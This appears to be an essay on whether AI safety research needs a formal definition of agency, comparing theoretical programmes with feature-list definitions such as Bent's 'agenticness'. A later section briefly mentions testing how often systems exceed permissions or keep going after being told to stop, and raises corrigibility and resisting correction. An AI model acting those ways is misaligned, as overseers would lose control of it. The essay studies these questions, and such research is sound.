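A critic replying to Altair objected that we already have two kinds of test case, people and current AI models. If a theory of agency applies to neither, the critic saw little reason to expect it to apply to the first dangerous system, which will probably be messy too. The critic added that one essential empirical question is in which respects these systems are well described as agents.

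Altair answered that he had meant experiments such as training a neural network, not all contact with reality. He constantly checks whether his assumptions seem realistic, and he wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. After a little over three years, he didn't have one and thought it might take several more. This is a reasonable defence of early-stage research, but until the theory makes a prediction, outsiders can't easily tell whether the work is progressing slowly or not at all.

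Learning theory has produced at least one rough test. Cole Wyeth, another commenter, had predicted that language models would come reasonably close to a universal predictor, which weights programs by length as AIXI does, without extra training. Wyeth reported that the models apparently did so, but called the evidence for the wider idea very loose. The test concerned prediction, so it could be done without deciding whether the models had goals.

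Altair's favourite comparison is with Alan Turing, who he thinks developed the theory of computation to build better computers. Two readers doubted this history. One pointed out that Turing's 1936 paper addressed a problem in pure mathematics, David Hilbert's question of whether a mechanical procedure could decide every question in a system of logic.

People used algorithms for over two thousand years without a general definition. To show that a procedure existed for finding the largest common divisor of two numbers, they only had to write one down. But to prove that no procedure could solve Hilbert's decision problem, Turing needed a definition that covered every possible procedure. Similarly, research on agents may need a definition only when someone makes a claim about all agents, or about everything that isn't an agent.

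Other groups have chosen different starting points. Researchers who study how minds form abstractions say they want to work out the whole core of a theory of agency before applying it, and they think anyone applying their current results directly to language models is probably confused. According to *We are confused about agency*, most established research programmes focus on one confusion relevant to safety. It names Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel as exceptions who work on the general problem, and says MIRI now concentrates on education and communication.

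### Definitions that list features

Computer scientists who build and test AI agents need a working definition sooner. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) describes two papers from one conference that use "agent" differently. In one, agents are language models connected in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, and in the other they are programs trained by reinforcement learning to play games such as hide and seek. Several benchmarks for AI agents test supposed components of agency without fully defining an agent.

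Bent proposes three minimum requirements:

1. **Impact:** the system's actions measurably and persistently change its environment.
2. **Goal-directed behaviour:** it plans and carries out several steps towards an objective, and adapts its goals to the environment.
3. **State awareness:** it keeps a representation of its environment between interactions and uses it to make decisions.

Systems that pass are graded on how they interact with the environment, learn, act autonomously, handle complex goals and stay coherent over time. Bent calls the result "agenticness" and avoids the word "agency" because of its philosophical associations.

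The requirements exclude a thermostat, which doesn't plan, and a basic chatbot that only maps inputs to outputs. But they can also separate systems that behave identically. Suppose one chess program stores the position between moves, while another receives the full position each turn and then discards it. Both could choose the same moves, but only the first has persistent state awareness. The second requirement also relies on the idea of a goal, which is what a mathematical definition would have to explain.

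*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* lists persistence, autonomy, goal-directedness and an open environment as features of agency. Its main distinction is that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". For example, some programs keep a cluster of computers running by following corrective steps that a developer wrote in advance, whereas an AI agent works out what to do after it is given a goal. The paper concedes that the underlying model is a fixed function while it runs, so the distinction depends on describing the system in terms of plans and tools.

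That level is right for many engineering problems. An operating system can limit how much memory a process uses, but the concept of a process doesn't cover whether finishing the job is worth the cost. Developers of an agent that can keep buying computing time need to set a budget and specify who may change the agent's goal. They can do both without knowing whether the agent truly wants anything.

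Feature lists are less useful for deciding who is responsible for what a system does. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle dispute the assumption that agency is purely a property of an individual system. For example, a program that sends an email depends on someone who gave it access to the account, and a list of the program's features leaves that person out.

### Questions that can and can't wait

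Testers can answer many questions by counting how often a system finishes a task, exceeds its permissions or continues after somebody tells it to stop. Everitt and colleagues measured how fully language models use their abilities, and they did not first decide whether the models were agents.

Such measurements have limits even when the results are perfect. Suppose a system breaks a rule with probability p on each run, and testers see no violations in 1,000 independent runs. If p were 0.003, this would happen only about 5 percent of the time, since (1 − 0.003)^1,000 ≈ 0.05. The testers can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.3 percent, but only for runs like the ones they tested. Shah's objection applies again when the system meets a different kind of situation.

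Researchers can measure how a system performs and behaves in specified situations without defining agency. They can also prove what a policy with low regret must encode without a definition, because the theorem's conditions are explicit. Research on corrigibility can begin without one too, but researchers need a precise account of what counts as a correction and what counts as resisting it. Guaranteeing that a system stays corrigible when it rewrites itself may require a more general theory of minds.

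The agent structure problem depends on a definition. Nobody can prove that training usually produces agents, or that every short and capable program is one, without saying which programs count as agents. Searching a large network, or a group of interacting programs, for an agent that nobody intended to create also requires a definition, because a search that finds nothing is informative only if we know what it would have detected.

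Some proposals for safe AI would also need a definition of agency built into the system. One reader suggested to Altair that an AI system could recognise the needs and goals of other systems and adopt them as its own provisional objectives. Its designers would have to decide whether it should serve a thermostat, an ant colony or a company as well as the people it meets. A list of clear cases wouldn't be enough, because the system would apply the definition to things its designers had never considered.
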